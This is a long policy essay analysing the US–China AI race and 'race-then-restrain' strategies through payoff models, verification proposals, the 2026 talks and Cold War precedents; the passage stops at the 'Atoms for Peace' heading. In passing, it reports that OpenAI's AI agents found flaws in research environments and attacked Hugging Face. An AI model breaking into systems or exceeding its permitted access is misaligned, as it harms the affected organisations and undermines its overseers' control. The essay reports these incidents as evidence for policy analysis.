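Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't race, racing yields 7 instead of 5, and if the rival races, it yields −2 instead of −6.5. Both countries therefore race and get −2 each, although each would have got 5 if neither had raced.

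The next table repeats the sums for higher risks.

| Risk if one races / both race | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Both pause | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 7 | −6.5 | −2 | 5 | Race |
| 30% / 50% | 1 | −9.5 | −8.75 | 5 | Whatever the rival does |
| 30% / 60% | 1 | −9.5 | −11 | 5 | Pause |

At 30% and 50%, a country prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. This is a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman described. Escaping it takes little trust, because a country does better by pausing if it sees more than about a 16% chance that its rival will pause. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. If they are right, no penalty would be large enough to matter, so an agreement would have to convince each side that the other will pause.

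If the risk of catastrophe is 30% when one country races and 60% when both do, pausing is better even if the rival races, but only because the second racer doubles the risk. If the risk were 30% whether one country raced or both did, a country facing a racing rival would get −4.25 by racing and −9.5 by pausing. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would lower both payoffs by the same amount, so racing would stay 5.25 points ahead.

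*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point by comparing AGI with nuclear deterrence. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a government strikes first only if the prize is worth more than:

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of acting. If π is 80% and I is negligible, the prize has to be worth at least a quarter of the damage, so doubling the damage doubles the prize required. A government that waits is safe, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In the AGI race, a follower that waits isn't safe, because it also suffers if the leader loses control, so in this model fear of the disaster doesn't deter anyone from racing.

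That conclusion depends on how much a second racer adds to the risk. It might add a lot, because a country with no close rival can spend longer on testing, and because two projects give two chances of failure. But Tegmark's own extreme case, in which any race is certain to end in catastrophe, supports the commenter. In that case, a country whose rival is racing gets −20 whether it races or pauses, so it gains nothing by pausing alone and can save itself only by getting the rival to stop.

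Some researchers build the prisoner's dilemma into their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability weighted by how hostile the two are. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. Many officials may see the dangers this way, but the formula doesn't show that they are right.

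### When the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't

The countries in this game start level, whereas race-then-restrain is about a leader and a follower. The model by Roussel and colleagues at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute includes that difference. The institute, which Tegmark co-founded, campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the preprint isn't independent support for his position. Its model has four parameters:

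- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead in things such as compute, research progress and economic size.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control is measured against the value of a safe win, so a cost of 3 means that the catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. Both states pay it.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure the states are that they can build superintelligence.

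Racing makes a state more likely to win, but the winner's AI then has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Depending on the four parameters, the states end up in one of four situations:

- In Safe Harmony, both pause because the catastrophe would be so costly.
- In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. This is typical when they are nearly level.
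- In Trust, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each will pause only if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

A plan to get ahead and then slow down risks ending in Subversion. In a column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha calls Amodei's September essay "a Subversion document", because Amodei assumes that China won't stop and wants to use export controls to keep it from catching up. Sinha adds that in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to think a catastrophe would be worse, not when it has fewer chips. The preprint doesn't say this explicitly, but its mathematics supports the claim.

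In the model, a laggard joins a pausing frontrunner if the cost of losing control, C, satisfies:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

W is the winner's advantage, and s is the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. B measures how much racing helps a state win and equals (1 − s) divided by the technological uncertainty. P is the frontrunner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, so it rises with the capability gap.

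With a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the condition becomes C ≥ 5.18P − 1. The capability gap is measured on an abstract scale that doesn't translate into months. At a gap of 0.2, P is 88% and the laggard pauses if C is at least 3.6. At a gap of 0.4, P is 98% and C has to be at least 4.1. If China put C at 3.8, it would pause at the smaller gap and race at the larger one, so widening the lead would turn Safe Harmony into Subversion. This counterintuitive result arises because only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe in this model, and a laggard that is far behind will rarely win, so it has little to fear from its own carelessness.

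Amodei could reply that a laggard that rarely wins is less dangerous. By the same formulas, as the gap widens from 0.2 to 0.4, a laggard's chance of beating a paused frontrunner falls from 38% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from about 6% to about 1%. Export controls could therefore make Subversion much safer without ending it. But the model stops when one state has built superintelligence. As Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, a state that lost the race might build its own anyway, and then the laggard's carelessness would still matter.

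Another way to lower the laggard's threshold is to reduce the winner's advantage. At a gap of 0.2, reducing the advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 3.6 to 2.2, while doubling the gap raises it by much less. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI would reduce the winner's advantage. American officials have been saying the opposite. Sinha cites Treasury Secretary Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, and notes that such statements put the winner's advantage at its maximum.

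Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, citing open letters, American polls and the growth of government AI safety institutes. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their plain-language account of the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still think racing is worth the risk. Most of their evidence comes from the United States and Europe, but if China is the laggard, only China's own estimate of the harm from losing control can end Subversion.

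### Sabotage

The laggard in this model can only race or pause. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a third option, which is to stop the leader from finishing. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this threat to deter states from seeking dominance.

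The game above shows why a threat of sabotage might persuade a country to accept a mutual pause. With risks of 10% and 20%, a country that races alone expects 7, and a mutual pause gives it 5. Suppose successful sabotage leaves the racer with 0, and the chance of success is k. Racing alone is then worth 7 × (1 − k), which is less than 5 if k is above 29%, so the threat could be enough even if the sabotage would probably fail.

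The flaws that OpenAI's agents found in its research environments give some reason to think that attackers could get in. But sabotage may not do lasting damage, because developers save copies of a model during training and can often restart a spoiled run from the last good one. Destroying a data centre would cause a longer delay, but it would also be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

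A rival planning sabotage also has to know when to act. Sinha points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. A government that couldn't tell the difference might attack an ordinary project or miss the dangerous one. And because the leader could use better AI to strengthen its defences, the rival would have a reason to strike before it was sure of the danger.

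Even if the threat of sabotage worked, it would hurt some versions of race-then-restrain more than others. A lead of a few months might not provoke sabotage, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to prevent the pursuit of a decisive lead. The threat would then restrain the leader before it was strong enough to dictate terms.

### Preventive attack

A preventive attack would go beyond sabotage to the open use of military force. A government could rationally choose one only if it believed that the leader was about to gain a decisive and lasting advantage, that an attack would stop this rather than delay it by a few months, and that it had no better option.

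Today China has little reason to believe any of these. Nobody knows when, or whether, AI will become decisive. American companies have spread their computing power over many sites, so one strike could not destroy it all, and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China also doesn't need a war to shrink a seven-month gap, because it has much easier ways to do so, including distillation through fake accounts and the use of smuggled or rented chips.

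The risk of attack probably stays low while the American lead is modest, but rises if race-then-restrain achieves the larger lead that supporters of its decisive-lead version hope for. Export controls and defences against distillation are meant to remove China's less drastic ways of keeping up, and a wider lead would make a decisive advantage more believable. An American slowdown could reduce the risk, provided China could see that the slowdown was real.

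### A move on Taiwan

Taiwan's factories make most of the advanced chips on which American companies train their models. An invasion or blockade could cut off that supply without a strike on American soil. Bauschard cites an FP Analytics report that describes this danger, and he adds that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

Invading Taiwan would be a slow way to stop the United States. American companies would keep their existing data centres, and so a large advantage in compute. An invasion would also need months of preparation that other countries could see. It would hurt China's own AI companies too, because they still depend heavily on American chips, many of them made in Taiwan.

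A Chinese leader might accept those losses if the United States lost more. China makes some AI chips at home, and the more self-sufficient it becomes, the less a war over Taiwan would set back its AI industry. Export controls give it another reason to become self-sufficient, though Anthropic argues that Beijing wanted this anyway. But China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and no available evidence shows how much an American lead would add to the risk of war.

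### Is China racing for the same prize?

All of these responses assume that China sees the race much as Washington does. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help bring it about.

The game shows how that could happen. Suppose China values winning at only 4, less than the 5 it gets from a mutual pause, while the United States still values winning at 10. With risks of 10% and 20%, China would get 1.6 by racing alone, so it would rather pause if the United States paused. But the United States prefers to race whatever China does. Once the United States races, China gets −4.4 by racing too and −6.5 by pausing, so China races. An American observer might then conclude that China had always wanted to race.

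The Chinese government's stated priorities are closer to this example than to a sprint for superintelligence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that since the release of DeepSeek's R1, China has increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth, encouraged its use across the country and tried to become self-sufficient in the technology behind it. *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025) quotes the official account of a Politburo study session in April 2025, where Xi Jinping said that AI could become "an international public good" and that China should help poorer countries to develop it.

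A government could say such things while racing in secret, so its actions are better evidence. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200 chips even when Washington allowed the sales. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two years would probably have taken every chip it could get.

Chinese companies have been less patient. They have found ways around the chip controls, and Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own programming skills within a year. Liu writes that if he held back, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He is only one employee, but Amodei gave the same reason in January 2026 for not slowing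 down. Liu also wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

The government's view may be changing as well. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) calls Claude Mythos a startling breakthrough. Li Yan is at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which Bishop describes as affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Li warns that the model, and the concentration of power in a few technology companies, may intensify competition between countries. American capabilities could thus persuade Beijing that winning the AI race matters more than it had thought.

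More capable models could also make Beijing more afraid of losing control. Singer and colleagues report that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions whose leaders include a former vice foreign minister and a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. The association mainly represents China in international discussions, and as of mid-2025 it didn't appear set up to test frontier models itself. These steps are evidence that Beijing is concerned, but not yet that it is willing to give anything up for safety.

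The evidence fits the view that Chinese companies want to reach the frontier, while their government cares more about growth and independence from American technology. On this view, the government isn't yet putting superintelligence ahead of its other goals, but it could start to if it came to believe that the United States was about to build superintelligence first and use it against China.

### Beijing's answer to the September essay

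China responded officially to Amodei's September essay within two days. *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, published by Global Times, quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "spreading threat narratives, provoking confrontation and engaging in malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. 吴 and 曹 (2026), in *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, also use the Chinese term for "threat narratives", which is milder than the word "fearmongering" used in English-language news reports. Guo had been asked about slowing AI down, and his reported answer neither accepted nor rejected the idea.

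Other officials were harsher. Stan, citing the Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". A senior Chinese security official published his own essay on the same day. *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that he accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

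The Global Times editorial objected mainly to the order of Amodei's steps. According to the summary in ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the editorial accused him of wanting to "strangle" China's development first, to widen the technological gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. The language is hostile, but the order it describes is roughly that of race-then-restrain. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, likewise complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down.

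The editorial also argued against containment by warning that excluding China would significantly increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. This argument serves China's interest in getting chips, and a state newspaper's editorial doesn't reveal what the leadership privately believes. But the editorial does show that Chinese state media treat loss of control as a real danger, at least when doing so helps their case.

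Beijing had also objected to restrictions before Amodei linked them to a slowdown. In May 2025, after the United States warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law, according to Bishop. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, published in Science and Technology Daily in June 2026, criticized Anthropic for recommending tougher measures against China instead of dialogue. Because Amodei's September essay tied a slowdown to new export controls, China's complaints about it are little evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown proposed without them.

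## Bargaining for limits from a position of strength

In the most ambitious version of race-then-restrain, China eventually accepts limits because refusing them has become the worse option. Amodei's 2024 terms, which Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, combine the threat of "robust military superiority" with the offer of a share in the benefits of powerful AI. To receive those benefits and avoid having to "fight a superior foe", the rival has to "give up competing with democracies".

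Under these terms the rival first gives up its own frontier AI, which it would need years to rebuild, while the coalition only promises to keep sharing benefits and not to attack. The rival can rely on some of the benefits more than others. Once the coalition publishes a cancer cure found by American AI, nobody can take it back, but an American company can cut off access to a model in a minute. The promise not to attack is the hardest to trust, and the threat doesn't work without it. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to dominate them whether or not they accept limits, they have no reason to accept any.

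### The four levels of coordination

By September 2026 Amodei was asking China for something more gradual. His essay described four levels of coordination, each more demanding than the one before, which HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車*, an article on a Hong Kong news site, summarizes:

1. **A ban on using AI to make biological weapons.** Both governments would have to outlaw this and make developers block requests for help with it. Each could test the other's public models by asking them for such help. Open-weight models are the difficulty, because their safeguards don't last, so a serious ban would also restrict which models companies may release that way.
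2. **Common tests before release.** The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks. The governments would have to agree on the tests, on what counts as failing and on who runs them. A test of hacking ability also reveals how good a weapon the model would make, so neither side would want to share every result. And a test before release misses models that companies only use internally, like the ones behind the attack on Hugging Face.
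3. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** This is the level that Amodei compares to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which capped missiles but left each side enough to deter the other. The two sides would need a unit of speed, a maximum in that unit and a way to measure it inside each other's companies.
4. **A worldwide slowdown or pause.** Every country with enough compute would have to take part and let others monitor its data centres, and they would have to agree on what to do about cheating. Amodei himself thinks this unlikely in the near future. An earlier Anthropic report set similar conditions for a pause. As Fudan University describes it, laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, with effective verification, so both the United States and China would have to join.

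A country needs little strength to get agreement on biological weapons, because neither government would gain from a pandemic. Strength matters more for a speed limit or a pause, which would take away China's chance to catch up. The essay contains little on how to persuade China to accept that loss. Sinha, in his column for The New Indian Express, counts three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

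### When strength helps and when it hurts

The political scientist James Fearon asked in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to trust its rival to keep the settlement. A small example shows how this applies to a lead in AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefits of advanced AI are worth 10 units, of which 1 arrives this year and the other 9 over all later years. Two countries can agree to divide these benefits, or they can enter an all-out contest through crash programmes, sabotage or war. In a contest, each country loses 1 unit and the winner gets all the benefits.

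If the leader has a 60% chance of winning the contest, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, and the rival expects 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Both countries therefore prefer any agreement that gives the rival between 3 and 5 to the contest. If the leader's chance is 80%, it expects 7 and the rival expects 1, so the rival's share under an agreement falls to between 1 and 3. Amodei is right that strength gets the leader better terms. But the two countries together save 2 by avoiding the contest in either case, so strength increases the leader's share without increasing their total gain from agreeing.

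Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) explains why bargaining can fail when one side is getting stronger. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of winning a contest this year, but its lead is growing and the chance will be 90% from next year on. The leader offers the rival 4, spread over the years, which is more than the 3 that the rival expects from a contest now. Next year, though, a contest would be worth only 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1 to the rival, so it could no longer credibly threaten one, and the leader could stop providing benefits. The rival can count only on this year's benefits, which are worth at most 1, so it chooses a contest now. Both countries end up worse off than under the agreement, the rival with 3 instead of 4 and the leader with 5 instead of 6.

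If the leader's chance of winning stays at 60%, the agreement can last. A contest next year would still be worth 0.4 × 9 − 1 = 2.6 to the rival, so the leader would have a reason to keep giving it at least that much. With this year's benefits added, the rival can count on as much as 3.6, which is more than it could expect from a contest this year. In this example, the agreement survives as long as the rival's chance doesn't fall below one third.

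This is awkward for a strategy of making the lead "as large as possible". If a large lead has stopped growing, the leader can get good terms while the rival keeps some protection. But export controls and AI that speeds up AI research could both keep the lead growing, which would weaken every promise the leader makes about the future.

A supporter could reply that China would lose too much by contesting the lead. If the contest set China back by 4 instead of 1, China would expect to gain nothing from it and might accept almost any offer. That may well be true of war, but China can also contest the lead by copying models, renting chips abroad and building its own, all of which is cheap enough that Chinese companies already do it. So the commitment problem would most likely lead China to refuse to stop competing rather than to attack.

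China also has a reason to resist a freeze, which would make its inferior position permanent. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks. Suppose Beijing expects its chance of winning the contest to rise from 40% to 50% by next year. Its position would then be worth 0.5 × 9 − 1 = 3.5 instead of 2.6, and it would want compensation for giving that up. Washington expects its chip controls to reduce China's chance, so it sees nothing to compensate, and both governments have a reason to wait.

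A much larger lead might end this disagreement by convincing Beijing that it can't catch up, which is what Aschenbrenner hoped for. But it would also leave China with nothing to bargain with afterwards. The leading country would have to bind itself in some other way, for example by giving China benefits that can't be taken back. Chips would be the most convincing benefit to give, but they would also shrink the lead the most.

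The commitment problem makes Lifland's proposal to pause first and negotiate afterwards look better. A pause is more believable than a promise because the United States gives something up immediately. While it lasts, a pause also stops the lead from growing, and the growing lead is the source of the commitment problem. But China could use the pause to catch up and never agree to anything, and the United States would then have to resume development from a smaller lead.

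The way governments talk about an adversary can also make it harder to agree on limits. Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats. He concedes that the study was about the public, not the leaders who make decisions. Still, an American president who has told voters for years that China is a grave danger may find it hard to get a treaty through the Senate.

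### What inspectors can count

The United States also has to worry about broken promises. 聯合新聞網's *狠踩大陸AI發展？* reports that Amodei warned against being naive in the September essay. If the democracies held back a lot and China then dropped out of the arrangement, he wrote, AI might be powerful enough to give China geopolitical dominance.

A lead gives some protection against cheating. Suppose both countries stop today, with the United States seven months ahead, and China secretly restarts at full speed. China needs seven months to catch up, so if inspectors notice after three, the United States is still four months ahead. If the United States cheats for the same three months, its lead grows to ten. Inspections good enough for the leader may therefore not be good enough for the follower, and this difference grows with the size of the lead.

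Inspectors would find it easiest to count physical things, and frontier AI needs many chips, with buildings to house them and electricity to run them. An Nvidia H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them use about 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A government would have trouble hiding that from satellites and electricity records. But 750 chips, about the number at which the Commerce Department's November rule starts to apply, use only one megawatt, an ordinary amount for a factory. A country could hide many sites of that size, and inspectors would have to trace chips from the manufacturer to find them.

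Counting chips also becomes less useful over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then three years from now 12,500 chips will be able to do what takes 100,000 today. According to Sinha, Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

The rate of self-improvement is much harder to observe than the missiles that SALT capped, which satellites could count. Sinha writes that Amodei's speed limit "requires a speedometer nobody has built". Even inside a company the rate is hard to define, because progress comes from people, compute and AI systems at once.

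Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly avoids this problem because, without measuring the rate of progress, an inspector with access to the company's records could check that it had waited. The inspector would still have to decide when training had ended and whether the model advanced the frontier, and a company that wanted to evade the rule could dispute both.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his own view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for legislation. Six waits of that length would total 360 to 540 days, which begins to resemble the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. The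 real delay would be shorter if companies could do other useful work while they waited.

### Technical proposals

Researchers have suggested ways to check what a data centre is doing without visiting it. In "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would rerun small parts of it to see whether it produces those snapshots. A developer who had trained a forbidden model would struggle to invent a false record that passed. The method works only for chips that the inspectors know about, so it also requires a reliable count of chips.

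*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six approaches to verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If one approach failed, another might still detect cheating. But many of the technologies either don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined opponent, such as a government trying to hide a superintelligence project.

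The Institute for Progress (IFP) treats verification as still needing development. In the full IFP report, Fist and colleagues recommend that national AI institutes build the technical capacity for it together. They also note that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July letter, which asked the American government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. No government could enforce a speed limit abroad with the tools available in December 2026, so this preparation matters even to people who don't yet want an agreement.

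### What inspection gives away

Better technology would not remove every obstacle, because inspectors learn things unrelated to the agreement. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help their own government attack it. If inspectors need to see more than a state can safely show, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

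This argument applies well to frontier AI. An inspector who checks a training run may learn the methods behind it, which are much of what keeps a company ahead. An American company would also fear that someone with access to its computers might steal a model's weights and end its lead at once. China has different secrets to protect. Washington would learn from an honest count of China's chips which ones were smuggled and through whom, and a saboteur could use a map of its data centres to choose targets.

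Some rules require countries to reveal more than others. Checking a limit on the total electricity that AI data centres use, similar to the cap on gigawatts that Continuations proposes, takes little more than satellite pictures and meters. But such a limit restricts harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and a country could still devote all its permitted electricity to self-improvement. A rule about self-improvement targets the danger far more precisely, but it requires inspectors to read the records of the most secret projects in either country. Shavit's method and the monitoring devices are meant to ease this trade-off, since a device could in principle confirm that a country had kept a rule and reveal nothing else. But each side would have to be certain that the other hadn't tampered with the device or hidden a way to spy through it.

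A neutral inspector might help. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process on verification and proposes that a body independent of any one coalition have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. China might show such a body things it would never show an American inspector. But both governments would still worry about leaks, and neither has offered to let a UN body restrict its companies.

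### The US–China talks of 2026

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that the prospects for talks with China are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It called a lead over the Chinese Communist Party a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms.

Four months later the two governments started to talk, while the American lead was well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wanted. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text uses "AI". Both mention a further exchange in or before November.

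The agreement left most practical questions open. The Greek site InfoCom notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents it would cover or what the two sides would tell each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

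In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent described slightly more ambitious plans. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This would be a step towards the second of Amodei's four levels, but sharing testing methods is much easier than agreeing on a test that a model must pass. None of the announced terms restricts what either country may build.

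In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to use their September talks to discuss the pace of development, a definition of urgent safety concerns, and ways to share research. IFP would use the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare for verification. Both proposals assume that talks can be useful with the US lead at its present size.

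The timing of the talks is weak evidence that American strength led China to negotiate. Supporters of Anthropic's view can point out that the American lead had grown before the talks began. Sacks estimated it at three to six months in 2025 and six to nine months in June 2026. But OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave both governments a concrete reason to want a warning channel. Both governments also had a trade truce to protect. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the AI agreement was part of an eight-point package that included tariff reductions on $30 billion of trade.

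McGuire's assessment gives Anthropic better support. VOA reports that he thinks the limited results in September may be close to the most the current relationship allows. If he is right, and if China's belief that it can catch up is part of the reason, a warning channel is possible with a small lead, but real limits may need a larger one. Nobody has tested the idea that real limits need a larger lead, and the commitment problem gives reason to doubt it.

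Amodei wants to negotiate and tighten export controls at the same time. In November he praised the White House for the incident channel, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. The coming year's talks should show whether this combination works. If Beijing agrees to common tests while the restrictions stay in force, Amodei will have good evidence that the two approaches are compatible. If Beijing offers such tests only in exchange for chips, he will have to choose between cooperation and export controls.

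### Limits without a lead

Tegmark's alternative requires no bargain at first. He points out that countries regulate medicines and aircraft to protect their own people, and thinks they could regulate AI for the same reason. Low-risk tools would face hardly any rules, while the most dangerous systems would need numerical evidence of safety. He writes that American regulators want a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and a nuclear reactor to have less than a 0.0001% chance of melting down per year. The makers of AGI would have to meet a comparable standard before developing it as well as before selling it, as already happens with research that could start a pandemic.

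Since nobody can calculate such a figure for AGI, the standard would amount to a ban on AGI until researchers learned to control it. International cooperation would come afterwards. Regulators would share information and then align their rules, partly so that companies could sell abroad more easily. The United States and China would eventually share an interest in stopping companies from moving to countries with weaker rules.

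The plan doesn't require an American lead or, at first, inspectors. Whether it would last depends on why each government keeps its standard. A country that approves a dangerous medicine harms its own patients and gains no power over its neighbours, so it has little reason to follow another country in lowering its standards. A country that approved AGI might gain a great deal of power if the system stayed under control. Tegmark argues that the system wouldn't stay under control, and that military leaders don't want weapons they can't control. As long as both governments believe this, neither has a reason to cheat or needs to watch the other closely.

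The plan then depends on that belief. Suppose American regulators insist on a one-in-a-million risk of losing control and Chinese officials decide that 1% is acceptable. China's standard is 10,000 times looser, so China builds AGI first. American officials who see this coming will be under pressure to loosen their own standard, which restarts the race. A government could also exempt its military, whose work foreigners would be least able to see. So the plan would need some verification after all, and both sides would need to share evidence about the danger. They could do that through the new dialogue even without agreeing on limits.

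Tegmark also argues that both countries have more to gain from controllable AI than from domination. A country with a fifth of the world economy could become at most five times richer by taking over the rest. If AI made the whole world ten times richer and the country kept its share, it would become ten times richer without a fight. But governments also want security, and a much richer country may still fear its neighbour.

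That fear would become more serious if researchers solved the control problem. Tegmark's standards would then allow AGI in any country whose developers could prove they controlled it, including China. The plan would protect against uncontrolled AI, but not against an authoritarian government whose AI works as intended, unless the two powers had by then agreed on how they may use it.

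## Nuclear precedents for arming first and limiting later

Amodei has used two Cold War episodes as models, Atoms for Peace for sharing benefits and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) for limiting a race. They are among four episodes from that period that are similar enough to race-then-restrain to test whether a country can arm first and agree on limits later.

| Episode | Who was ahead | Offer | Soviet response | Result |
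|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The US, the only country with atomic bombs | International control, with the US giving up its bombs last | Refusal | A Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | The US, by roughly ten to one in warheads | Civilian nuclear technology for peaceful use | Participation, while still arming | International inspections, but also plutonium for India's 1974 test |
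| Missiles with several warheads, 1968–1974 | The US, by about five years | No serious ban while the US was still testing | Building its own | A larger arms race |
| NATO's dual-track decision, 1979 | The Soviet Union, in medium-range missiles in Europe | Talks about the missiles that NATO planned to deploy | Walking out in 1983, accepting a ban in 1987 | Both sides destroyed these missiles |

### The Baruch Plan

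In early 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen atomic bombs and nobody else had any. A committee led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, drew up a plan to put the technology under international control, and Acheson (1946) sent its report to the secretary of state in March. The committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do advanced nuclear work itself, reasoning that an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a threat. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

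President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed the terms. He wanted violators to face guaranteed punishment, which the Soviet Union could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. In his speech of 14 June 1946, he called this "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

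The Soviet Union replied within days that countries should first ban and destroy the weapons and set up controls afterwards. Each government wanted the other to give up its protection first. The Soviet Union never accepted the plan, and on 29 August 1949 it tested a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, built partly with information from spies. That July, the CIA had still thought the most likely date was mid-1953, so it overestimated how long the American lead would last by about four years.

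Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda for talks in December 1945, which suggests that they either had little interest in it or wanted to appear uninterested. The historian David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open about theirs. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Baruch's changes ruined a good chance of agreement. It is better evidence that a monopoly does not by itself make a rival accept control, since the Soviet government kept working on a bomb while only the United States had one.

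### Atoms for Peace

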